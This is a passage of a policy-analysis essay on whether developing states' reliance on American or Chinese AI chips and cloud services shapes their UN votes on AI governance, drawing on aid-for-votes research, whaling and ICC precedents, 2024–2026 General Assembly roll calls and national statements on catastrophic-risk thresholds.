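Many developing states side with China without any inducement. Nurullayev and Papa examined 219,625 votes from 1991 to 2020 on which the United States disagreed with China and Russia. Their study provides a useful baseline for like-mindedness, because a country that votes with Beijing on Palestine or sanctions usually does so for its own reasons. China may therefore need to buy fewer votes than the United States does, and a high rate of agreement with China is very weak evidence of Chinese influence.

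Chinese loans are harder to study than American grants because many of the contracts have secrecy clauses, which can leave researchers with the wrong amount, the wrong date or no record of the loan. This makes it hard to check whether money arrived just before or just after a vote.

China's clearest purchases of diplomatic support have concerned Taiwan. After Costa Rica switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 2007, China gave it a 35,000-seat stadium worth $100 million, which The Journalist's Resource describes as a visible show of appreciation. Iran paid the Solomon Islands $200,000 in 2008 in exchange for future General Assembly votes against Israel. In both cases the buyer wanted specific decisions that it could easily check, and a supplier could check a vote on a catastrophic threshold just as easily.

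### Whaling limits

The International Whaling Commission is a closer parallel to AI thresholds than the General Assembly is, because its members vote on binding limits. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast for and against. In 1982 the Commission set the limits for commercial whaling to zero, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions. A member that objects in time is not bound by a change, which is why Norway can still legally hunt whales.

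Both sides recruited states to vote with them in the International Whaling Commission. Membership more than doubled in the few years before the 1982 vote, as anti-whaling governments and campaigners encouraged states with no whaling industry to join. From the 1990s onwards, a growing number of Caribbean, West African and Pacific states supported Japan. Landlocked states joined both sides, with Mali and Mongolia supporting Japan and Austria, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg opposing it.

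Under the three-quarters rule, one vote against a new restriction offsets three votes in favour. This made it fairly easy for Japan to block measures such as a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Pacific. But Japan also needed three-quarters of the votes to lift the ban, and it never came close. Its best result was a 2006 declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, which passed by 33 votes to 32 and had no legal effect. Japan left the Commission in 2019.

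Two officials have said that aid played a part. In 2000 Dominica's fisheries minister, Atherton Martin, resigned after his government voted with Japan against the South Pacific whale sanctuary, and said Japan had threatened to hold back fisheries projects. A year later a senior Japanese fisheries official told an Australian broadcaster that Japan used promises of development aid to win support. The Japanese government denied buying votes. Some of these states may also have agreed with Japan, since small islands that depend on fishing could fear that a whaling ban would lead to bans on other catches.

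Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, explains why whaling is a cleaner test than most UN votes. In most organisations the agenda keeps changing, and donor coalitions change with it. In the Whaling Commission, two fixed groups of donors opposed each other on one issue for three decades, while recipients varied in which side they took. Researchers can therefore compare the aid a recipient got from each group before and after it switched sides. Like the Security Council research, this design tests whether donors respond to votes, but it cannot directly show how many recipients would have voted differently without the aid.

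The best-documented threat in the whaling dispute was against Japan, which had formally objected to the 1982 ban. Japan agreed to withdraw its objection after the United States threatened to cut Japanese access to fish in American waters. Japan soon lost most of that fishing anyway, as American boats took over the catch. The threat led one of the world's richest states to change its position on an international limit.

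### The campaign over the International Criminal Court

After the International Criminal Court opened in 2002, the United States asked governments to sign bilateral agreements promising never to surrender Americans to it. A US law barred military aid to court members that refused, except NATO countries and some other allies. In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries. Congress added limits on some economic aid in late 2004.

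About a hundred states signed. That total overstates the effect of the threats, because many signatories, including India, had not joined the court and gave up little by signing. Of the four states scored earlier for AI dependence, Zambia and Burundi signed, while Kenya refused and lost military aid. South Africa and Brazil also refused.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, asked why some states signed agreements with the United States not to surrender its citizens to the International Criminal Court and others refused. She argues that American power and the threat of military sanctions only partly explain who signed. Many of the governments that refused said that they valued the court, and many also said that a state should keep its word once it has joined a treaty. Governments could cite such principles to hide other motives, but a poor country that did so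 would still be giving up aid.

The states that held out were punished only temporarily. American commanders complained that the suspensions were reducing their contact with Latin American armed forces and leaving room for China. In 2006 the White House lifted the limits on military training for 21 countries, and the remaining restrictions ended within a few years.

### What carries over to AI supply

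AI supply may be more like trade than aid, because cutting off a cloud customer costs a government's own companies revenue, while cutting a grant saves the government money. Carter and Stone argue that countries that trade heavily with the United States can defy it more easily because punishing them is too expensive. In their data, however, raising a country's trade with the United States to $10 billion lowers its estimated chance of voting with Washington only from 12.5 to 12.2 per cent.

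Donated computing credits and cheap loans resemble the kind of aid that bought the fewest votes. A finance minister can pay teachers with budget support but not with cloud credits. American export packages and tied Chinese loans restrict her in the same way. If the pattern that Dreher and colleagues found applies to AI, such deals should win few votes.

Threatening to cut off a state's cloud services could be more effective than threatening to cut its aid. A cloud cut-off takes effect the same day, while stopping a grant reduces the recipient's budget the next year. Research on aid provides little evidence about punishments this fast, so it could understate how much a state that relies heavily on a foreign cloud would give up to avoid one. Delaying a chip licence is more like cutting aid because it does its damage slowly.

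Rivalry between suppliers should make punishment rarer. In Carter and Stone's data, the chance that a typical recipient suffered a sharp aid cut after opposing the United States rose from 2.6 per cent between 1985 and 1989 to 6.3 per cent after the Cold War. For poor countries it rose from 2.4 to 7.4 per cent. Carter and Stone think that competition with the Soviet Union for the developing world had made American threats less credible. Competition with China could have the same effect now, at least for cloud services and models, which both countries can supply. It would protect a state much less if Washington withheld chips, because China has few to spare.

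These percentages also give a rough idea of q, the chance of retaliation in the decision rule from the previous section. With the invented values used there, a government would oppose its supplier on a binding limit as long as q was below 14 per cent, and almost all of the estimates are lower. But they come from non-binding resolutions, and the Security Council research suggests that Washington watches more important votes more closely, so q could be higher for a binding limit.

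The State Department could link aid to an AI vote without a new law by including an AI resolution among the votes it calls important. But the United States has less aid to withhold than it did in the years these studies cover. It closed its development agency, USAID, in July 2025. Chip licences and access to models could therefore become a larger part of what it can offer or take away.

The states that refused to sign the court agreements could also say they were keeping a promise. No treaty on catastrophic AI thresholds exists yet, so a government under pressure would have no such promise to cite. A supplier could probably influence states more easily while they were negotiating a threshold than after they had ratified one.

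## How have dependent states voted on AI so far?

Since 2025, developing states have mostly voted against the American position on AI at the United Nations, including states that rely on American chips and cloud services. When Washington turned against a 2025 resolution on military AI, only two developing states appear to have openly moved with it. One was Burundi, which hardly uses AI. The United Arab Emirates, which depends on American chips, did not vote on the resolution in committee. The strongest possible sign of caution towards a supplier came in November 2026, when more than 40 states abstained on a Russian resolution about civilian AI. These votes are weak evidence of how the same states would vote on a catastrophic-risk threshold, because states lost little by opposing a supplier on these texts and no UN vote found so far has set a limit on how capable an AI system may become.

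### The recorded votes

The General Assembly was not divided over AI at first. In March 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe AI without a vote. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries use AI, which 140 states backed, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. These resolutions reveal little about individual states' positions, because neither required states to vote yes or no.

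The table lists the recorded votes found so far. Drafts on security usually go to the General Assembly's First Committee, and drafts on development go to the Second Committee, before the full Assembly votes. Every UN member can vote at both stages.

| Text | Stage and date | Yes–no–abstain | US | China | Developing states that joined a supplier in a small minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Assembly, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Yes | Yes or absent | None |
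| Military AI | Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Yes or absent | With the US: Burundi, North Korea |
| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | Did not vote no | With the US: Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, North Korea |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained | With the US: Burundi, North Korea. With China: Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
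| Members of the scientific panel on AI | Assembly, February 2026 | 117–2–2 | No | Yes or absent | With the US: Paraguay |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, October 2026 | 163 yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Russia's text on AI governance | Second Committee, November 2026 | 79–57–42 | No | Yes | Neither side was small, but Paraguay voted no with the US |

"Yes or absent" appears because the UN's meeting summaries usually name only the states that voted no or abstained. The December 2025 results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which leaves out the names when a group is large, so it doesn't identify the 44 states that abstained on nuclear command. For October 2026, only the number of yes votes was found, in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. No votes from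 that session on military AI or nuclear command were found.

North Korea belongs to the Group of 77 but gets nothing from American suppliers, so its votes alongside Washington are a coincidence.

The nuclear text is the closest to catastrophic risk. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. This would limit where militaries may use AI, however capable the model. Six nuclear-armed states voted no: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The dispute seems to be more about nuclear weapons than AI supply, since 118 states backed the text and 119 backed the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the same morning. The Central African Republic, which has relied on Russian fighters for its security for years, had at least as much reason to follow Moscow as Washington.

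Still, some developing states that depend on American AI could be among the 44 abstainers, and a few more may have avoided the vote altogether. Only 171 states voted on this text, compared with 176 to 181 on each of the other texts from that meeting for which the UN gives results.

Neither the United States nor China voted yes on autonomous weapons. A government worried about offending either could have abstained, as China did. But more than a hundred of the Group of 77's more than 130 members must have voted yes, since two voted no, four abstained and at most sixteen did not vote.

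### When Washington changed sides

The resolution on military AI is the best test so far, because the American position changed while the subject stayed the same. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced it in 2024 as a call for states to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI in warfare, and the United States voted for it. The 2025 version added a three-day meeting in 2026 to exchange views, and the United States voted against it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation feared a first step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

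If dependence on American AI influences votes, some states that had voted yes alongside Washington should have voted no, abstained or stayed away in 2025. The totals show no such shift. Yes votes rose from 165 to 166 in the First Committee and from 159 to 167 in the full Assembly.

A few states did move. In the 2024 committee vote, North Korea and Russia voted no, while Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi also voted no, and Argentina also abstained. Ethiopia either voted yes or missed the vote, and Syria did not vote. Burundi and Argentina were the only developing states whose recorded votes moved toward the US position, though either could have missed the 2024 vote rather than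 changed its mind.

Burundi is a poor fit for the claim. It scored zero for dependence at every layer of the AI stack, so an American supplier had almost nothing to take away. It also opposed the United States on other subjects in the same weeks. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records that it voted for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which only Argentina, Israel and the United States opposed, and for a text on the UN's Disarmament Commission, which only the United States opposed. Russia had voted against the military AI resolution in both years, so Burundi may have been following Moscow, or it may have had reasons of its own, which the list does not include.

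Argentina is the better candidate. The Oxford census found no AI cloud region there, so Argentine companies probably rent most of their AI computing abroad, much of it from American firms. But Argentina also sides with Washington on matters unrelated to AI, as it did on the Middle East text. In 2024, only Argentina, the United States, Israel, Britain and Micronesia opposed a resolution on multilateral disarmament. In an automatic United Nations transcript from the Assembly's 2025 session, Argentina's delegate disassociates the country from every paragraph that conflicts with its foreign policy. He adds that peace and security are the UN's central mission and everything else is secondary, which is close to what American delegates say.

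The timing complicates the obvious explanation, which is like-mindedness. President Javier Milei was already in office for the 2024 vote, but Argentina abstained only after Washington had changed its position. Either the government was following the Trump administration or it wanted something in return. It had good reason to want American goodwill, because the US Treasury had agreed a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina in October 2025, a few weeks before the committee voted. If dependence did influence this vote, the swap is a likelier cause than a cloud contract.

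Most developing states did not change their position. Singapore, South Africa, Thailand, Uganda, Viet Nam and Zambia were among those that voted yes in 2025, according to the UN's list. The United Arab Emirates cast no vote, although on the same day it voted for the Disarmament Commission text that the United States alone opposed. Six months earlier it had accepted American security conditions in exchange for a partnership that depends on American chips, so it could have withheld its vote out of caution. The missing vote could also have been an accident, and the UAE was not among the opponents or abstainers when the full Assembly voted in December.

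Voting yes was also fairly safe, because no EU member voted no or abstained, and a supplier can hardly punish 166 states. Few dependent states followed Washington's change of position in this vote on a popular, non-binding text, but the result does not show what would happen if a supplier singled out a few governments before a close vote.

### The panel vote and the 72 states that cast no vote

The UN General Assembly agreed by consensus in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's forty members and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the request for a vote, as did Mexico, which is not a member of the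 group.

Only Paraguay joined the United States. Israel, which had sided with Washington on all three military texts in December, supported an EU statement that welcomed the panel. The UN's summary includes no reason for Paraguay's vote. Paraguay doesn't habitually follow Washington. It neither opposed nor abstained on the military AI and autonomous weapons texts, and it was the main sponsor of the Disarmament Commission text that only the United States opposed. It is one of the few states that recognise Taiwan instead of Beijing, which gives it a reason to stay close to Washington. Its first government-backed AI project, which began in the first half of 2026, might have made American suppliers more important to it, but nothing published connects the project to the vote.

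The 72 of 193 members that cast no vote are more worrying, since some may have stayed away out of caution. The UN's summary does not list the absentees, so nobody can yet check each country's record. Attendance at comparable votes gives a rough indication of whether caution kept some away.

| Vote in the full Assembly | States that voted | States that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI, December 2024 | 166 | 27 |
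| Cooperation with a group of post-Soviet states, August 2025 | 134 | 59 |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 177 | 16 |
| Scientific panel, February 2026 | 121 | 72 |

More states attend the December meetings because the Assembly votes on dozens of security texts in one sitting, so the August vote is a fairer comparison with the panel vote. It took place at the meeting that set up the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports a result of 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, which leaves 59 states absent. If that is normal for such a meeting, the panel vote had 13 more absences than usual. But this baseline comes from only one meeting, and the United States was the lone opponent there too, so a few of the 59 may also have been avoiding a vote against it.

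The December 2025 meeting allows a second check on whether governments skipped the military AI vote to avoid opposing Washington. Delegates were already in the room to vote on dozens of texts, so a government could easily have not voted on that one. The UAE may have done this in committee a month earlier, but turnout in the full Assembly doesn't suggest that many governments did. On military AI, 177 states voted, compared with 176 to 181 on the other texts.

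Some states may have missed the panel vote for more ordinary reasons. The Assembly often fills posts without a vote, and it filled two seats on a UN inspection body that way at the same meeting. A small mission that expected this had little reason to send anyone. Other states may have lost their vote over unpaid UN dues. Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to bring their arrears back below the limit.

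Some absences may still conceal agreement with the United States. Argentina and Burundi had voted no or abstained on every AI text in December, but neither is listed as opposing or abstaining in the panel vote. If they were absent, the recorded result slightly understates sympathy for the American position. Their absence would reflect alignment with the United States, which in Burundi's case could hardly be due to supplier influence.

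With the full roll call, a researcher could calculate how often each absent state misses plenary votes. An absence would be worth explaining if the state misses only 3 per cent of votes, but not if it misses half. If the claim is right, the absent states that rarely miss votes would be heavy users of American AI.

### Russia's resolution

In November 2026 the Second Committee voted on a Russian draft to support the panel and the dialogue. The draft's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Its thirteen points cover only civilian AI. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the draft's aims as preventing a small group of countries and companies from monopolising AI and giving developing countries wider access.

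This was the first recorded vote on AI to produce a real split, with 79 in favour and 57 against. China voted yes and the United States voted no. The draft offered developing states much of what they say they want, yet at least fifty of the Group of 77's more than 130 members did not vote for it.

Russian sources report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47. A count of 47 would mean that 183 states voted, about as many as voted on two other drafts that EconoTimes reports from the same session. But one of those drafts also had 47 abstentions, so the outlet may have copied the wrong figure. The official roll call could not be found, nor could any result from the full Assembly, which was due to vote on the text in December.

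Either number is unusually high. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, for a ban on being first to put weapons in space, an idea based on a draft treaty from Russia and China. The AI draft drew slightly more no votes, but about forty fewer states voted yes and about forty more abstained. Caution towards an American supplier would produce this pattern.

It is also what a clumsy draft would produce, and the reasons that governments gave fit this explanation better:

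- Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.
- Mexico voted yes but asked for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had started.
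- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

A government that abstained out of fear would not admit it, so the Zambian statement is weak evidence on its own. But such fear should have been strongest in the countries with the most to lose, and several of these voted against the American position. Nakanune, a Russian news site citing the agency TASS, names Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar among the supporters. India and Qatar had both joined Pax Silica, the American-led technology coalition. Brazil voted yes five days after a new US rule requiring licences for its advanced chips took effect. These names are not a fair sample, because they come from Russian media, which had strong reason to pick prominent supporters. They do show that some of a large American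 supplier's biggest customers in the developing world still voted for a Russian text.

If all 27 EU members voted no, at most 22 developing states did. EconoTimes names nine other opponents, of which only Paraguay is a developing state, and that leaves 21 unidentified. Some of those are probably European countries outside the EU or other American allies.

Statements from Zambia and Mexico suggest that many governments support the panel and the dialogue but did not want Russia to speak for them. The EU welcomed the panel in February and opposed this text in November, so a no vote was not always a vote against UN work on AI. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, instead told Sputnik that the supporters were countries that do not want a handful of states and corporations to dictate their digital future, which would imply that the abstainers had given in.

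### India, Zambia, Kenya and Burundi

India scored highest for dependence, mostly on American firms, and of the four states it has voted least like the United States. It did not vote against or abstain on military AI in either year, or on the panel, and it voted for Russia's draft.

Zambia relies on Chinese-built data centres. It voted for the military AI text in committee in 2025, which fits China's apparent position. But China abstained on autonomous weapons and Zambia did not. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft, which China voted for, a few months after signing the founding agreement of WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation. That abstention was a small departure from China's position, and Zambia's stated reason for it did not concern China or the United States.

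Kenya, which has both US and Chinese suppliers, is not on any of the published lists of opponents or abstainers, so it either voted yes or did not vote each time. I have not found its vote on the Russian draft.

Burundi depends on neither supplier, and it voted with the United States on all three texts in December 2025. If supplier influence explained these votes, India would have voted closest to the United States and Burundi furthest from it, the reverse of what happened. Four states are too few to settle the question, and Burundi is unusual, but the profiles do not support premise 3, that a supplier's leverage over a state changes its votes.

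### What it cost to oppose a supplier

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the military AI resolution mainly called for talks among governments. None of these votes required an American company to change a product. Under the decision rule above, they fall under the symbolic resolution case, where retaliation is unlikely.

There is some evidence that governments judged this correctly. Singapore voted for the military AI text in November 2025 despite American opposition, and the United States still admitted it to Pax Silica within about three months. The American directive of June 2026 also did not visibly reduce support for the autonomous weapons text, which received 164 yes votes in the full Assembly in December 2025 and 163 in the First Committee in October 2026. The comparison is rough because one vote was in plenary and the other in committee, and the states voting yes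 may have changed.

Neither the UN's summaries nor the press reports of these votes mention American or Chinese lobbying. That is weak evidence that none took place, because private lobbying would not appear in either. If the sponsors had already softened a text to keep a powerful state's support, the roll call would show broad agreement but not the concession. The Group of 77 hinted at something like this in August 2025, when Iraq's delegate said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in negotiating the panel. He did not say who had asked for it.

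### The autonomous weapons talks

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human approving the strike, come closer to setting limits because many governments want binding rules. The possible rules concern what a weapon does and how much control people have over it, so they would not set a threshold for general AI systems. But some would be prohibitions, and the United States opposes making the rules binding.

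The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

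Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The treaty has 128 parties, but some of the 98 may not have joined it. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

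The states that asked for binding rules did so openly, and those rules could eventually restrict American and Russian weapons. This is a harder case for the claim than a resolution about holding meetings. But the risk they took was limited, because the conference works by consensus and they could be fairly sure that others would block a binding mandate. A list of the 98 would show how many depend on American AI, and would let readers check whether the same governments keep asking once a binding text looks likely.

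Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Geneva conference gave experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the outcome the least that the parties could agree on. Developing states had mostly voted against the American position in New York, but in Geneva a few objectors were enough to keep the word "negotiate" out of the text.

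## What limits would these states choose without supplier pressure?

Judging by their own documents, these states would probably not choose much stricter limits than the ones they support now. Premise 4 is that they would vote differently on AI limits without their suppliers. No government publishes the threshold it would choose in private, so the closest evidence is what governments write when a supplier has little reason to press them: national AI strategies, African Union and Group of 77 texts, and contributions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. These documents hardly mention catastrophic risk, and none found so far proposes a limit on how capable an AI system may become. In them, governments mostly ask for computing power, money and training.

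Suppliers can still influence these documents. China works with the G77 on its statements, and technology companies lobby over national strategies. But a national strategy doesn't bind US or Chinese companies, so a government that wanted strict limits could call for them there at much less risk than in a vote on a binding text.

### How often do they mention catastrophic risk?

No published study found so far counts how many developing states mention catastrophic risk or capability limits. Iluobe and Selvan's study of African policy comes closest. They read every document in full and rated it by hand, scoring the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, prominence of safety and how specific the plans for institutions were. For prominence of safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, four countries medium-high, South Africa medium and six low.

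A high safety score doesn't mean that a strategy discusses catastrophe, because the rating covers ethics, governance and risk management of every kind. Iluobe and Selvan treat the larger dangers separately as "structural safety", which includes concentrated power, weakened democratic control and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. They found such concerns "largely absent" from the documents but give no number, and their conclusion says that existing strategies seem to pay structural risks no attention at all. It is therefore unclear whether a few strategies mention these risks or none do.

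The ratings also rest on two authors' judgement, and their method section describes no check on whether another reader would have agreed. The sample leaves out speeches where AI was a side topic and some documents the authors could not translate.

The African Union's continental strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, sorts the risks of AI into four groups, according to Okolo and Raji:

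- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and pressure on water supplies
- system-level risks, such as bias and poor data protection
- structural risks, which here means unemployment, intellectual property, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

None of the groups covers a model that is too dangerous to build or release.

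The G77 took a similar position at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asks for permanent programmes to build skills and institutions, voluntary funding, practical projects from the Dialogue and better coordination within the UN. It supports safe AI and human oversight, but adds that countries need concrete help to put these principles into practice. The group would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology. The statement mentions neither catastrophic risk nor capability limits.

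Individual governments said much the same. In the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening plenary, six of the first eleven government speakers represented developing states. El Salvador, Libya, Eswatini and Lesotho spoke for themselves, Uruguay for the G77 and China, and Zambia for a group of states interested in AI capacity-building. None of the six named catastrophic risk or proposed a capability limit. Georgia, which is not in the G77, was the only one of the eleven to mention existential risks.

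Eleven speakers are a small sample of a meeting that drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The delegates had just heard Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warn that there is still no technical guarantee that AI systems will follow human instructions, but most of them had presumably already written their speeches. The subject was not in the conclusions either. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the meeting's co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps in infrastructure and skills, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for international cooperation.

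The organisers also received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, governments were the only type of participant to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. These rankings don't show which groups care about danger, because each respondent could choose up to four of seven themes, according to the question reproduced in the Global Digital Rights Coalition's submission (2026). A government could therefore choose both capacity-building and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", a theme that covers a faulty medical chatbot as well as an AI-designed pandemic. The ITU's summary also does not separate rich governments from poor ones.

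### Do some states want strict limits and keep quiet?

A government that keeps quiet out of fear doesn't document it, so this explanation is hard to test directly. If such silence were common, though, there should be indirect evidence of it.

One sign of supplier pressure would be a general reluctance to criticise suppliers, but the record shows the opposite. The G77 told the Dialogue that AI governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warns that the Global South risks entrenching its dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on its own national data. Neither text names a country or a company, which makes the criticism safer. China could also easily endorse the G77's criticism,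 since many listeners would think first of American firms.

Another trace would be stricter demands from people whom a supplier cannot easily punish. Researchers and campaigners don't have to worry about their country's chip licences, so if fear were silencing governments, one might expect these groups to call for the missing limits. The African researchers behind the safety agenda of Segun and colleagues take catastrophic risk seriously and include it in their definition of AI safety. Their five-point plan calls for:

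1. a policy approach that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first
2. an African AI safety institute
3. public education about AI
4. an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
5. a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

None of these is a ceiling on capability, although a safety institute could later recommend one.

Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that campaigners discussing "red lines" in Geneva wanted bans or moratoriums on AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights and dignity. Such a ban depends on what a system does to people, not how capable it is. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wants the Dialogue to move beyond what it calls a narrow focus on AI safety at past summits and address harms that many countries, especially in the Global South, already experience. These groups do not speak for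 governments, but their positions suggest that the interest in present harms is sincere.

A few governments sound stricter than the rest. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, told the plenary that voluntary principles are not enough and that countries need enforceable national and cross-border rules. He also said that AI systems should not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". This comes closer to a catastrophic threshold than anything else the six speakers said, since a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human control would be such a threshold. But he did not say where the limit should fall, and he spent more time on culture, local capacity and protecting children.

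The other candidate is Morocco, which Iluobe and Selvan conclude has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI. It has done so despite being a close military partner of the United States. Morocco and Eswatini are evidence that some developing states would accept stricter limits, but both have voiced their concerns openly. Many other governments have also publicly backed binding rules on autonomous weapons against American wishes. Some states may well hide a wish for strict AI thresholds, but no published work so far identifies one.

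### Would they put access first anyway?

The record fits this explanation better. El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, told the plenary that the challenge was not to slow technological progress but to build frameworks of trust around it. Iluobe and Selvan consider the idea that safety is a "luxury good" that governments will buy only after dealing with shortages in health, education and electricity. They accept part of this but object that some harms, such as disinformation and lost jobs, have already arrived.

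The clearest argument against strict limits is in Zambia's statement for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China helped to set up. The statement claims that all countries have an equal right to design, develop, deploy and use AI. A limit that froze AI development while American and Chinese companies were ahead would be hard to reconcile with that right. The group also urged states to avoid unilateral economic measures that break international law. Beijing often makes the same complaint about American sanctions, so China may have shaped the wording. But the group did ask for cooperation on safety through shared risk-assessment tools and test data.

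But putting development first does not mean opposing a threshold. Many developing states spend almost nothing on nuclear policy and still support the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A ceiling that applied to five companies abroad might cost them even less. None of the statements rejects such a ceiling, and quite possibly nobody has ever asked these governments about one. Their resistance would depend largely on whether they thought it would also hold back their own developers.

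### Can a threshold deepen dependence?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises American security policy for treating the computing power behind a model as a measure of its danger. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Gupta and Reddie argue that when computing power triggers regulation, it becomes a barrier to entry for developers in the Global South, who then have to rent software or infrastructure from rich countries. They regard this as enforced underdevelopment, though Washington sees it as a safety measure.

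If they are right, a developing state has a good reason to oppose compute thresholds even without supplier pressure, because it wants to depend less on suppliers.

One could reply that catastrophic thresholds would bind only the largest developers. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* records figures for 2025 given by Costa Rica's co-chair of a session at the Dialogue. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The two supplier states therefore produced about 88 per cent, and few of the other 13 models can have come from developing states.

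A rough calculation shows how much room is left below the line. The South Korean consortium mentioned earlier trained its 519-billion-parameter model on at most 1,536 H200 chips in about 73 days, or 6.3 million seconds. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the total would be:

1,536 × 10^15 × 6.3 million ≈ 10^25 operations

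Real training runs use chips at well below full speed. One of the largest national models outside the United States and China was trained in South Korea, which is much richer than most G77 members, and it used less than a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold. Most of the other government-backed models trained from scratch are far smaller.

Part of the disagreement arises because Gupta and Reddie discuss two different policies together. A training threshold applies to a single very large run, while the Biden-era chip rule would have capped how much advanced computing power many countries could import. An import cap could slow a Kenyan university that trains small models, but a training threshold of 10^26 operations would not affect it. In their passage on the Global South, Gupta and Reddie name no local developer that a training threshold has stopped.

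The reply has two other weaknesses. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese companies have trained state-of-the-art models on chips that complied with American export controls. If dangerous capabilities come to require less compute, regulators will have to lower a compute threshold or it will become useless. A threshold of 10^24 operations could cover laboratories in Bengaluru or São Paulo. A threshold based on tested capabilities would avoid this problem, but it would still apply to latecomers that caught up.

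The other weakness concerns open-weight models. A strict rule on dangerous capabilities would probably stop developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Yet Lesotho told the Dialogue that open models can reduce dependency and lower costs, and Zambia's group also asked for them. A threshold on release could deprive these states of the one layer of the AI stack that a supplier cannot switch off. Security arguments for restricting release also come from within Africa. Segun and colleagues warn that armed groups such as Boko Haram and al-Shabaab already use open-source AI tools for propaganda.

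The argument that limits deepen dependence is therefore weak against a high training threshold but fairly strong against chip quotas or a ban on powerful open models. A government that cares about its independence could sensibly support the threshold and oppose the quotas and the ban.

### How many have no settled view?

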